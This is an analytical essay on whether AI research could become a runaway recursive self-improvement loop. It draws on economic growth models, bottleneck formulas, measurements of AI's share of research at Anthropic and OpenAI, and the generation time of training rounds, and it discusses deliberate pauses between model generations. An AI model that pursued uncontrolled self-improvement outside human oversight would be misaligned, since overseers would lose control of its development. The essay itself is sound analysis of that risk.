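Demographers disliked the forecast. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), they pointed out that the population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. In 1962 one of them, Harold Dorn, expected the forecast to prove unreliable in record time, but it did well for another thirty years. Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and population did not fall behind the formula until about 1993.

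The day passed quietly, with the world's population at about 8.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference held in Vienna to mark the day, where the topics included the possibility of a singularity in AI.

### Why the loop broke

The forecast did not fail because of the nine-month limit. When the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, population was still taking more than thirty years to double. Birth rates then fell, and the global rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

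Von Foerster and colleagues had suggested almost exactly this remedy: a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate by about half and the average family to just over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant the paper partly as a tongue-in-cheek warning against relying on past data when a system can regulate itself. Cohen thinks the formula failed because it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

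An extended version of Kremer's model explains why they might have made this choice when they did. Population cannot respond to new technology instantly, because people take time to have and raise children. As technology improves faster and faster, it gets ahead of population, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, people who get richer have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer. The loop therefore makes people rich enough to stop having the additional children it depends on.

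In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the fall in birth rates in the same way. World output has grown much faster in recent centuries than it did thousands of years ago, yet income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. Davidson argues that models in which people produce ideas can explain both facts, because better technology used to lead to more people and now mostly makes people richer.

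This gives proponents a fairly good reply to the example of computers that help build better computers. Engineers have done most of that work since 1960, while population growth was slowing. Better chips made the engineers more productive and the companies richer but did not lead to a larger next generation of engineers.

### The same returns with human and machine researchers

The answer also avoids the dilemma about diminishing returns, because the same *r* can produce steady growth with human researchers and an explosion with machines. Suppose twice as many researchers make twice as much progress (λ = 1) and β is 5/6. Then *r* is 1.2, and the growth rate of technology *A* is proportional to *L*/*A*^(5/6), where *L* is the number of researchers.

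If the number of human researchers grows by 5% a year and technology grows by 6%, *A*^(5/6) grows by 5%, as fast as *L*, so technology's growth rate stays at 6%. If technology grew any faster, the difficulty of finding ideas would grow faster than the number of researchers, and growth would slow again. In general, technology's growth rate settles at *r* times the growth rate of researchers. Kremer takes the corresponding formula from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it because economic growth had not sped up after the Second World War.

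Now let machines do all the research, starting with the same number of researchers and the same 6% growth. Whenever technology doubles, the number of machine researchers doubles too. Their number is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is 6% × *A*^(1/6), which keeps rising. With both versions compounded continuously from *A* = 1, the results are:

| Years | Human researchers: *e*^(0.06*t*) | Machine researchers: 1/(1 − *t*/100)^6 | Yearly growth with machines |
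|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 8% |
| 50 | 20 | 64 | 12% |
| 75 | 90 | 4,096 | 24% |
| 90 | 221 | 1 million | 60% |
| 100 | 403 | infinite | infinite |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. The only difference is that the number of human researchers grows by 5% a year regardless of technological progress, while the number of machines depends on that progress.

The semiconductor industry resembled the human case. Its research increased eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.7% a year. With an *r* of about 5, that gives growth of about 34% a year, or a doubling every two years. Returns far above 1 are therefore compatible with decades of steady progress, although this calculation does not confirm the estimate of *r*, which comes from the same figures.

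The example also shows that closing the loop doesn't have to cause a sudden change. After 25 years, the machines in the table are only slightly ahead of the people. A fast explosion also requires the machines to greatly increase the amount of research when they take over. If they start with ten times as much research capacity as the people they replace, growth begins at 60% a year and the curve reaches infinity after ten years instead of a hundred.

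*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its forecast on an increase of this kind. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because programs became ten times as efficient and the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold. If this continued until AI contributed as much to research as people do, total research effort would increase about thirteenfold in the following year. Even with an *r* of 0.3, the paper's estimate for the economy as a whole, technology would then double more than once a year for as long as the trend lasted. Technology could therefore accelerate dramatically even if returns were too low for a self-sustaining explosion. But the forecast depends on AI being able to do researchers' work, and growth in the number of AI systems is not evidence that they can.

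### Did growth follow a single accelerating curve?

Paul Christiano relied on this history in his comment on the Princeton CITP blog. He said that population and almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long term, though only exponentially since 1950, and that the simplest models of technology and growth would predict this. Kremer's figures support him on population, so Felten was too quick to say that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially.

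David Roodman studied the same question in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over many thousands of years. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports that the model makes an explosion practically inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman calls this implausible but does not think it invalidates the approach. If the model also allows people to use up natural resources, an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term, and that its future could take very different courses.

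The 2047 date is probably too early, because the model does not account well for the break. Roodman estimates that the growth rate of output rises in proportion to output raised to a power *B* of about 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth nearly one and a half times as fast. Without the random shocks, output would reach infinity after a number of years equal to 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. To get there in the 28 years from 2019 to 2047, the economy would already have to be growing by about 6.5% a year, roughly twice its actual rate. Von Foerster's formula likewise matched nearly two thousand years of data and then failed within 35 years.

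Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions whether the figures for early centuries are good enough to support any such curve. Roodman responded that critics should not focus on whether *B* is exactly 1, as in Kremer's simple model, because any value above zero leads to a singularity if the curve continues. He is right, but poor data could make *B* look positive when growth actually consisted of a few sudden jumps.

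The data are weak. Kremer's table gives world population as 5 million in 5000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC and 100 million in 500 BC, and such round numbers are rough estimates. The output figures for the ancient world are partly derived from the same estimates. As Hanson (2000) explains, the economist Brad De Long used the same population estimates as Kremer. De Long then filled in missing output figures using a relationship between income and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950.

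Hanson reads this history as a series of *growth modes*. Within each mode, the economy grows exponentially at a constant rate, and that rate jumps when a new mode begins. According to figures that Hutter quotes, the economy doubled about 280 times faster after the shift to farming, and then 60 times faster again after the shift to industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the present doubling time of fifteen years to between three weeks and three months.

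Kremer's own table does not clearly support either reading. Population grew by an average of 0.08% a year from 3000 BC to the time of Christ, by 0.04% over the next thousand years, and by 0.12% between 1000 and 1700. Kremer's simple model predicts that growth would keep speeding up, because population was larger in each period than in the one before, but growth slowed for a thousand years. Hanson's farming mode, with a doubling every 900 years, implies a constant 0.08%, which is about right as an average but not for each period.

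Yakovenko's more recent analysis combines features of both. Population grew faster than exponentially for most of the time since 3000 BC, but on two different curves. On the first, it would have become infinite in 3130. Around 1700, the speed of growth roughly quadrupled and population moved to a second curve, on which it would have become infinite in 2030. It left that curve after 2000. So Elizabeth I could not have predicted the date nearly as well as von Foerster and colleagues supposed. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. If that is correct, the largest acceleration in the record required a new source of energy as well as more people with ideas, and adding researchers alone might not repeat it.

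Proponents who accept Hanson's reading could instead answer Felten that no loop has broken and the economy is still in its industrial mode. But that reading does not explain what starts a new mode or why machines should start the next one, and two earlier jumps are not much to base a forecast on.

### What machines would have to replace

A comment on *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* observes that the population is about four times what it was in 1880 but economic growth is not four times as fast, and asks why adding machine minds should do any better. This is a good objection to Kremer's simple model, in which four times as many people would mean four times the growth rate. It is weaker against the version in which ideas get harder to find. In that version, a larger population only keeps growth going, and growth speeds up permanently only if the number of researchers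 grows at an ever faster rate. A proponent therefore has to show that machine researchers would keep multiplying as technology improves, not just that there would be many of them.

Machine copies may also be worse than people at adding new ideas. Kremer's model gives each new person a separate chance of being lucky or clever enough to invent something. A thousand copies of one program have the same training and might all try the same approach. In the example above, if this lowered λ from 1 to 0.5, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and growth would slow even though machines did all the research. Developers can reduce the problem by giving each copy a different task. Human researchers duplicate each other's work too, so it is hard to say whether people or machines would waste more effort.

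Among the proponents, Christiano and Davidson can use the broken loop without contradicting themselves, because both accept that growth accelerated in the past and then became steady. The loop also helps defend the argument based on centuries of acceleration. Its supporters can now say that growth sped up because people multiplied, rather than because tools improved tools, and that machines would multiply in the same way. Good's argument does not depend on this history, but he could accept this account of why faster computers have not been enough. The account also fits Yudkowsky's view that engineers' brains limited progress more than their computers did.

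Kurzweil cannot easily adopt this answer, because it depends on the acceleration having stopped, and he projects the historical curve forward on the assumption that technology is still following it. Vinge has a smaller difficulty. He expected the runaway to follow soon after machines slightly surpassed people, but if this answer is right, a single such machine would be only one more researcher among millions. To set off the runaway, it would have to be cheap enough to copy in very large numbers.

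All of them would also have to accept that machines must replace human researchers almost completely. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, their slowly growing numbers would still limit progress.

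## People still do part of the work

Engineers have used computers to improve computers for decades, but people have always done some of the steps. A proponent can therefore answer Felten that nobody has yet run the loop Good described, in which machines alone design their successors. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* says the models behind ChatGPT have not programmed themselves into ultraintelligence because people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress.

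The self-improvement loops that have run without people were narrow. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned the game of Go by playing itself millions of times, without using human games. Within days it could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players. But people had written its learning method, and it got better at choosing moves, not at designing programs that learn.

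### Why human intelligence did not explode

People are a problem for this answer because they have had general intelligence for tens of thousands of years, and plenty of reasons to want more of it. If human-level intelligence is enough to start an intelligence explosion, people should have started one long before anyone built a computer.

Yudkowsky has replied since the mid-2000s that people do not improve themselves in the relevant sense, because nobody can rewrite the part of the brain that plans or remembers. People learn, practice, and make discoveries that help them make more discoveries, but they do it with brains much the same as those of ten thousand years ago. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would be improving the thing that makes the improvements, which people have never done.

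Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson thought human intelligence had been helping to improve the brain for a long time. One argued that people use their brains to choose partners, so each generation's intelligence has helped shape the brains of the next. Another reader answered that a person can choose only among the partners available, and may well prefer one who is funny or seems faithful. Choosing a partner influences evolution slightly, but it doesn't let anyone use an insight about brains to make a much better one.

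A more serious objection is that we should treat a person with books, mathematics and a computer as a single system, and that this system has improved enormously. That is reasonable, but the brain is still the one part nobody has been able to upgrade, and it may hold back the rest.

Brains also can't be copied or sped up. When John von Neumann died in 1957, his abilities were lost, and every new mathematician has to grow up and learn the subject from the beginning. A company whose program did research as well as he did could run a thousand copies of it the same day, and run them faster on next year's chips.

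One reader asked Yudkowsky whether people changing the genes that build their brains would count as the same kind of self-improvement. He expected slow returns, because we know little about how genes affect the brain and the children would need about 18 years to grow up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would change society hugely but would not be an intelligence explosion.

The argument about rewriting has held up less well than the one about copying. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that understood every part of its own program. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and neither its developers nor the model can read them the way a programmer reads code. The model is therefore hardly more able to edit its own mind by hand than a person is. But it can help write the software that trains its successor, and that may be enough for an intelligence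 explosion.

Chalmers's version of the argument allows for this. In his 2010 article, he argues that people will probably build human-level machines by an *extendible method*, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, so more intelligent machines will soon follow. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it is not extendible, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He expects machine learning to qualify, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

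This explains the human case well. Parents produce intelligence without knowing how they do it, so a more intelligent parent is not much better at it. But it does not explain why AI has not led to an intelligence explosion, because developers have had an extendible method for years. They have repeatedly made language models more capable by training larger ones on more text. They have lacked a model that can take over the job of extending the method.

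### The bottleneck formula

How much it matters that people still do part of the job depends on how long their part takes. Suppose that a project used to take people one year. Machines take over a share *s* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and do it *m* times as fast. The machines' part now takes *s*/*m* years, while the human part still takes 1 − *s*. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

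1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors when only some of its work can be divided among them. The speedups are:

| Share automated (*s*) | Machines 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | infinite |

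If machines do half the work instantly, the project still takes six months, because people need that long for the other half. With *s* at 0.9, replacing machines that are ten times as fast as people with machines a thousand times as fast less than doubles the overall speed. Halving the human share always doubles the maximum overall speed. Automating the first half of the work raises it from 1 to 2, and going from 98% to 99% automation raises it from 50 to 100.

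Most of the benefit comes only when machines take over the last of the human work, which gives proponents a plausible explanation for why decades of computing have not produced a Singularity. Computers took over calculation, simulation and much of circuit layout, and did them millions of times faster than people could. But if engineers still needed half of the original time for everything else, the pace could at most have doubled.

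### Two centuries of automation without runaway growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies the same logic to whole economies. Machines have been taking over human tasks for about two centuries, from spinning and threshing to bookkeeping, yet income per person in the leading economies has kept growing at roughly 2% a year. In the paper's model, production requires many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they have with food. Workers move to the remaining tasks, and growth increasingly depends on these, which the economists describe as "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

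In this model, automation can continue for centuries without speeding up growth. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year and do them at almost no cost. Each year people can concentrate on 2% fewer tasks, so output per person rises by about 2%. After a century, machines do 87% of the original tasks and output per person is 7.5 times as high but still growing at 2% a year.

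If machines instead take over 2% of the *original* tasks every year, the human share falls in a straight line to zero. Output per person doubles after 25 years, is five times as high after 40 years and fifty times as high after 49, and goes to infinity at 50. Gradual automation can therefore produce a finite-time singularity, but only if the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first. So far, history looks more like the case where machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, probably because people automate the easy tasks first and keep finding new tasks to do.

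Aghion and colleagues also found that if machines did all research, income could become infinite in a finite time. They found that a single essential step in research only people can do is enough to prevent this.

Proponents can fairly object that every machine in this history took over particular tasks, while a machine that could learn any task would take over all the remaining ones at once. No such machine has existed, so the record can't rule this out. But it does show that a great deal of automation can happen without any acceleration.

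### How much AI research machines do now

In the best-known experiment on this question, which METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They did 246 real tasks on open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

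The bottleneck formula can't produce a slowdown, because it leaves out the time people spend writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Suppose AI does half of a job ten times as fast, but dealing with the AI takes 64% of the time the whole job used to take. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.64 = 1.19 times as long as before, which matches the 19% slowdown METR found.

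That result was soon out of date. In February 2026 METR published early figures from a second experiment. Programmers who had also taken part in the first one needed about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It decided to redesign the experiment because people had become too reluctant to work without the tools.

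METR's later study of Anthropic found much larger effects, and attributed most of a doubling in the company's pace to AI. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these estimates little weight because they came from informal Slack polls and because faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

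The formula shows how both figures could be roughly right. METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. If employees do their own work 12 times as fast, then that work would account for only about 44% of the time that progress would take without AI. The rest would be things they cannot speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. Doubling the employees' speed from 6 to 12 times normal would then have raised the company's speed only from about 1.6 to 1.7 times normal.

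Anthropic publishes something close to a direct measurement of *s*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records and concluded that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

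*s* can't be either percentage and probably lies between them, since a model that collaborates on a task does some of the work but not all of it. If *s* were 0.26, AI could speed the company up by a factor of 1.35 at most, which is less than METR's estimates imply. If *s* were 0.9, the maximum would be tenfold.

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research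 infrastructure.

The company also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That happens to match the figure for Anthropic, but it is based on what researchers said they would trade, not how much they produced.

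People still contribute most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

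Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have other causes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### A success rate is not the share of work automated

OpenAI's 46% describes only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. It leaves out the work they kept for themselves, including most decisions about what to study, so putting it into the formula as *s* does not show that AI can make research at most 1.85 times as fast. The figure can also rise without any change in the agents if researchers get better at choosing suitable tasks, and OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the improvement.

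A success rate also leaves out the time it takes to find the failures. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. With a success rate of 46% and half an hour of checking, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of about 30%. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how easy it is to recognize a good result. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone can build on it.

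The error can also go the other way. A failed attempt may contain useful code, and an agent can try something overnight that no researcher would have had time for. Such work adds to progress without replacing any human hours, so *s* does not include it.

Epoch AI's tests show that a model can score highly on a task without finishing the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and had people grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the standard on any task. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had reported an average of 65% for the leading models of the time, so scores are rising fast. But when a model scores 82%, a person still has to find and fix the remaining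 18%, which may take longer than the rest of the task did.

Hong also found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Of these weaknesses, this preference matters most for a loop without people, because the loop needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. If a model judges its successors by how closely they resemble its own work, it could keep approving changes that make them worse.

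Task lengths are misleading too. Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An eight-hour day is thirty 16-minute steps. If each succeeded 80% of the time and no error could be repaired, an agent would finish the day's work about once in 800 attempts. But OpenAI's agents complete 35% of tasks between four and eight hours long, so they evidently recover from many of their mistakes. The success rate on short tasks is therefore a poor guide to the rate on long ones, and neither rate measures how much of a research project could go ahead without people.

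### Is a machine slightly better than one person enough?

The answer that people still do part of the work fits the record well. It explains why better computers did not speed up progress for decades and why progress has sped up now that machines do more of the research. If it is right, research should speed up by much larger factors as *s* approaches 1, unless something other than people is holding it back. If machines did 90% of the original work almost instantly and research still went only twice as fast, people could not be the main bottleneck.

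This answer, however, is hard to reconcile with the premise that a machine at or slightly above human level is enough to start an intelligence explosion. In an OpenAI poll that Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. There has still been no explosion, because the model is much better than the engineer at some things and much worse at others, and people have to do the things it does badly.

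If a machine were instead slightly better than a good researcher at every part of the job, including choosing problems and judging results, its owners could copy it, and *s* would go to 1 almost at once. The premise then holds, but "slightly better than a person" now refers to the machine's weakest necessary skill rather than its average, which is a much harder standard to meet. A machine that met it would probably be far better than any human at most other things, as today's models already are at recalling facts.

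Good's 1965 definition fits this answer because it requires a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. His 1962 essay is less clear, because an educated machine with Newton's gifts might still need people for work that Newton never did. Vinge's argument has a bigger problem, because this answer supports a quick step from human-level to superhuman machines only if "human-level" means equal to people in every skill that research requires.

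*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Soares and Bensinger, claims only that a "sufficiently smart" AI will rapidly improve until it leaves people far behind. They concede that people may first build very powerful AI that has done little to improve itself. The claim fits everything that has happened so far, but unless somebody specifies how smart is sufficient, it would fit another century without an explosion equally well. Proponents can make it more testable by stating it in terms of *s* and predicting how fast research will go when people do a half, a tenth or a hundredth of the original work.

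Research could also become extremely fast while people were still involved. If machines did 95% of the work almost instantly, research could be up to twenty times as fast, and a year's progress would take about 18 days. That would probably be explosive by Good's definition, but it would not be runaway, because research could not get more than twenty times as fast until people found a way to reduce their 5% of the work.

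### Rearranging work around people

Proponents can reply that the bottleneck formula is too strict, because it assumes every project needs the same human steps however cheap the machines' steps become. Organizations can redesign their work, and they do. When American factories first bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

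AI companies may already be redesigning research in this way. A researcher can have agents run twenty experiments and look at the best three, instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the average number of experiments among OpenAI researchers who ran them reached a record in August 2026, as the company used Codex more and had more computing power. By October, two-thirds of its researchers were running four or more agents at once at busy times.

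The model of Aghion and colleagues can be used to estimate how much such changes could help. It includes a number σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, projects need every kind of work in fixed proportions, and the most that unlimited machine work can achieve is a speedup of 1/(1 − *s*), as in the bottleneck formula. If σ is between 0 and 1, the maximum is

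(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the maximum speedup is the square of the earlier figure. Automating half of the work then allows a fourfold speedup instead of a twofold one, automating 90% allows a hundredfold speedup, and automating 99% allows a 10,000-fold speedup. If σ is 1 or more, there is no maximum, because enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. A proponent who believes σ is that high does not need to assume that machines will replace people completely.

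How easily machines can replace human judgment probably depends on the kind of research. People had little to check in AlphaEvolve's work, because automatic tests could measure which programs ran faster. There is no such test for whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and a wrong choice may not become obvious for years. More experiments also produce more results that someone has to interpret. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI warned that hard-to-automate tasks could limit progress as they take up more of its researchers' time.

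This reply also weakens the answer it is meant to defend. If researchers can easily rearrange their work so that machines make up for a shortage of people, it is harder to blame that shortage for decades without an explosion, during which computing power grew a billionfold or more. The most plausible response is that older computers were poor substitutes for researchers, because they could calculate but could not read a paper, write a program or suggest an experiment. Language models can do all of these, so σ may be much higher now than it was for most of the history of computing. A proponent who says this should expect the recent acceleration to continue even while people still do some of the work, provided there are enough chips to run both the agents and their experiments.

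## Rounds of improvement that take time and hardware

Even if machines did all of the research, they would still have to wait for some things. Training a large language model can keep a data center busy for months, new chips need factories, and new drugs need trials on people. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips can delay a round of improvement. A proponent can therefore answer Felten that thinking faster does little to shorten a round, and that too few rounds have gone by for an explosion.

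### Generation time

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The research equation leaves out generation time and treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. But an AI company has to build a better system before that system can help with its successor.

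If every round of improvement takes a year, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so growth cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the gains are. Suppose a system starts at a level of 1 and every year adds the square of its current level. Over the first five years it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after the sixth it is above ten trillion. If it instead grew continuously, at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level, it would reach infinity after one year. Year-long rounds therefore allow growth far faster than exponential, but not a finite-time singularity.

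For a singularity, the rounds must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. They do if each takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 illustration. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 months and so on, for example, all fit into 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, where the tenth takes a tenth as long as the first, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement that the total be finite the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many ever-shorter stretches. If the rounds meet this condition, the gains don't have to grow, because adding the same amount infinitely often already gives unlimited improvement.

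The table gives the number of rounds completed under four schedules:

| Length of rounds | After 24 months | After 36 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … months | 3 | 10 | 82 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … months, but never under 1 | 5 | 17 | 41 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … months | infinitely many | – | – |

Ord thinks it particularly likely that rounds have a minimum length, as in the third row. If each round improves the system by the same percentage, growth speeds up until the rounds reach that minimum, then continues exponentially at the faster rate. With monthly rounds that each double performance, the yearly gain would be about 4,000-fold. Performance would never become infinite, but few people would deny that this is an explosion.

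The length of rounds alone is a poor explanation for why the Singularity has not already happened. Suppose that chips improve in two-year rounds, that the first round doubles their speed, and that the multiplier grows by 10% each round, to 2.2, then 2.42 and so on. After fifty years they would be 2.6 trillion times as fast as chips that had doubled in speed every round. The multiplier for real chips did not grow like this, so a proponent who blames slow rounds must also explain why it did not. The explanation would again be weak feedback, diminishing returns or the work that people still do.

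### How long a round takes now

Some rounds of improvement already take only seconds, such as a program rewriting its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. Better methods of *pretraining*, the long phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, take months to produce gains. Ord says the slowest rounds, which replace today's most advanced chip-printing technology, take decades. The quick rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also advance.

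The whole process could speed up as in the halving example only if every indispensable step kept getting shorter. In Forethought's report on software, Eth and Davidson describe how this could happen to training. If a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. If it could do this repeatedly, runs would approach zero length. Companies would have a good reason to do it, because during rapid progress a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. But each cut uses up efficiency that could have gone into a better model, and testing, copying data and starting up thousands of chips all take some time.

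Leading companies now produce new models every month or two. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed results for unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. These intervals are not generation times, because a company can develop several models at once, and one finished in September may come too late to influence one finished in November. Several models may also share pretraining. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practice tasks that a computer can check.

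Anthropic has also begun to lengthen its rounds deliberately. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), the company delayed pretraining its next flagship model by six weeks and introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations, which would allow at most four to six rounds a year. By Ord's argument, this minimum generation time would prevent a finite-time singularity, but if each round doubled performance, AI could still improve 16- to 64-fold a year. These delays are too recent to explain why the Singularity has not already happened.

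### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Suppose an AI company gained a million machine researchers overnight but no extra chips for experiments. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, so most of the machine researchers might have to wait for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses for which computing power could run short: testing ideas, running the machine researchers, and training the next model.

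How much a shortage matters again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labor and chips. There is no limit to the speedup if σ is 1 or more. If σ is below 1 and chips and researchers initially count equally, unlimited research labor can speed up progress by a factor of at most

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The limit is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 6 when it is 0.71, 32 when it is 0.83 and 1,024 when it is 0.91. This formula is stricter than the one for human work because people can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, while experiments already use the chips for the work that only chips can do.

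Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the price of computation and the amount used for research. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of chips and people as chips became cheaper relative to pay. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

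They also tried assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, rather than computation as such. The estimate then fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

The same purchases lead to opposite answers about whether computation can replace researchers, depending on whether we use the price of computation or the price of a large experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. But the biggest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment on that scale rose faster than pay. Since companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments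 even as they became more expensive, they probably cannot do without them.

If the first estimate is right, an explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips as long as returns to research, *r*, are above 1. If the second is right, it could happen only if ideas became easier to find as technology improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. It would also be an awkward assumption for a proponent, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from machines.

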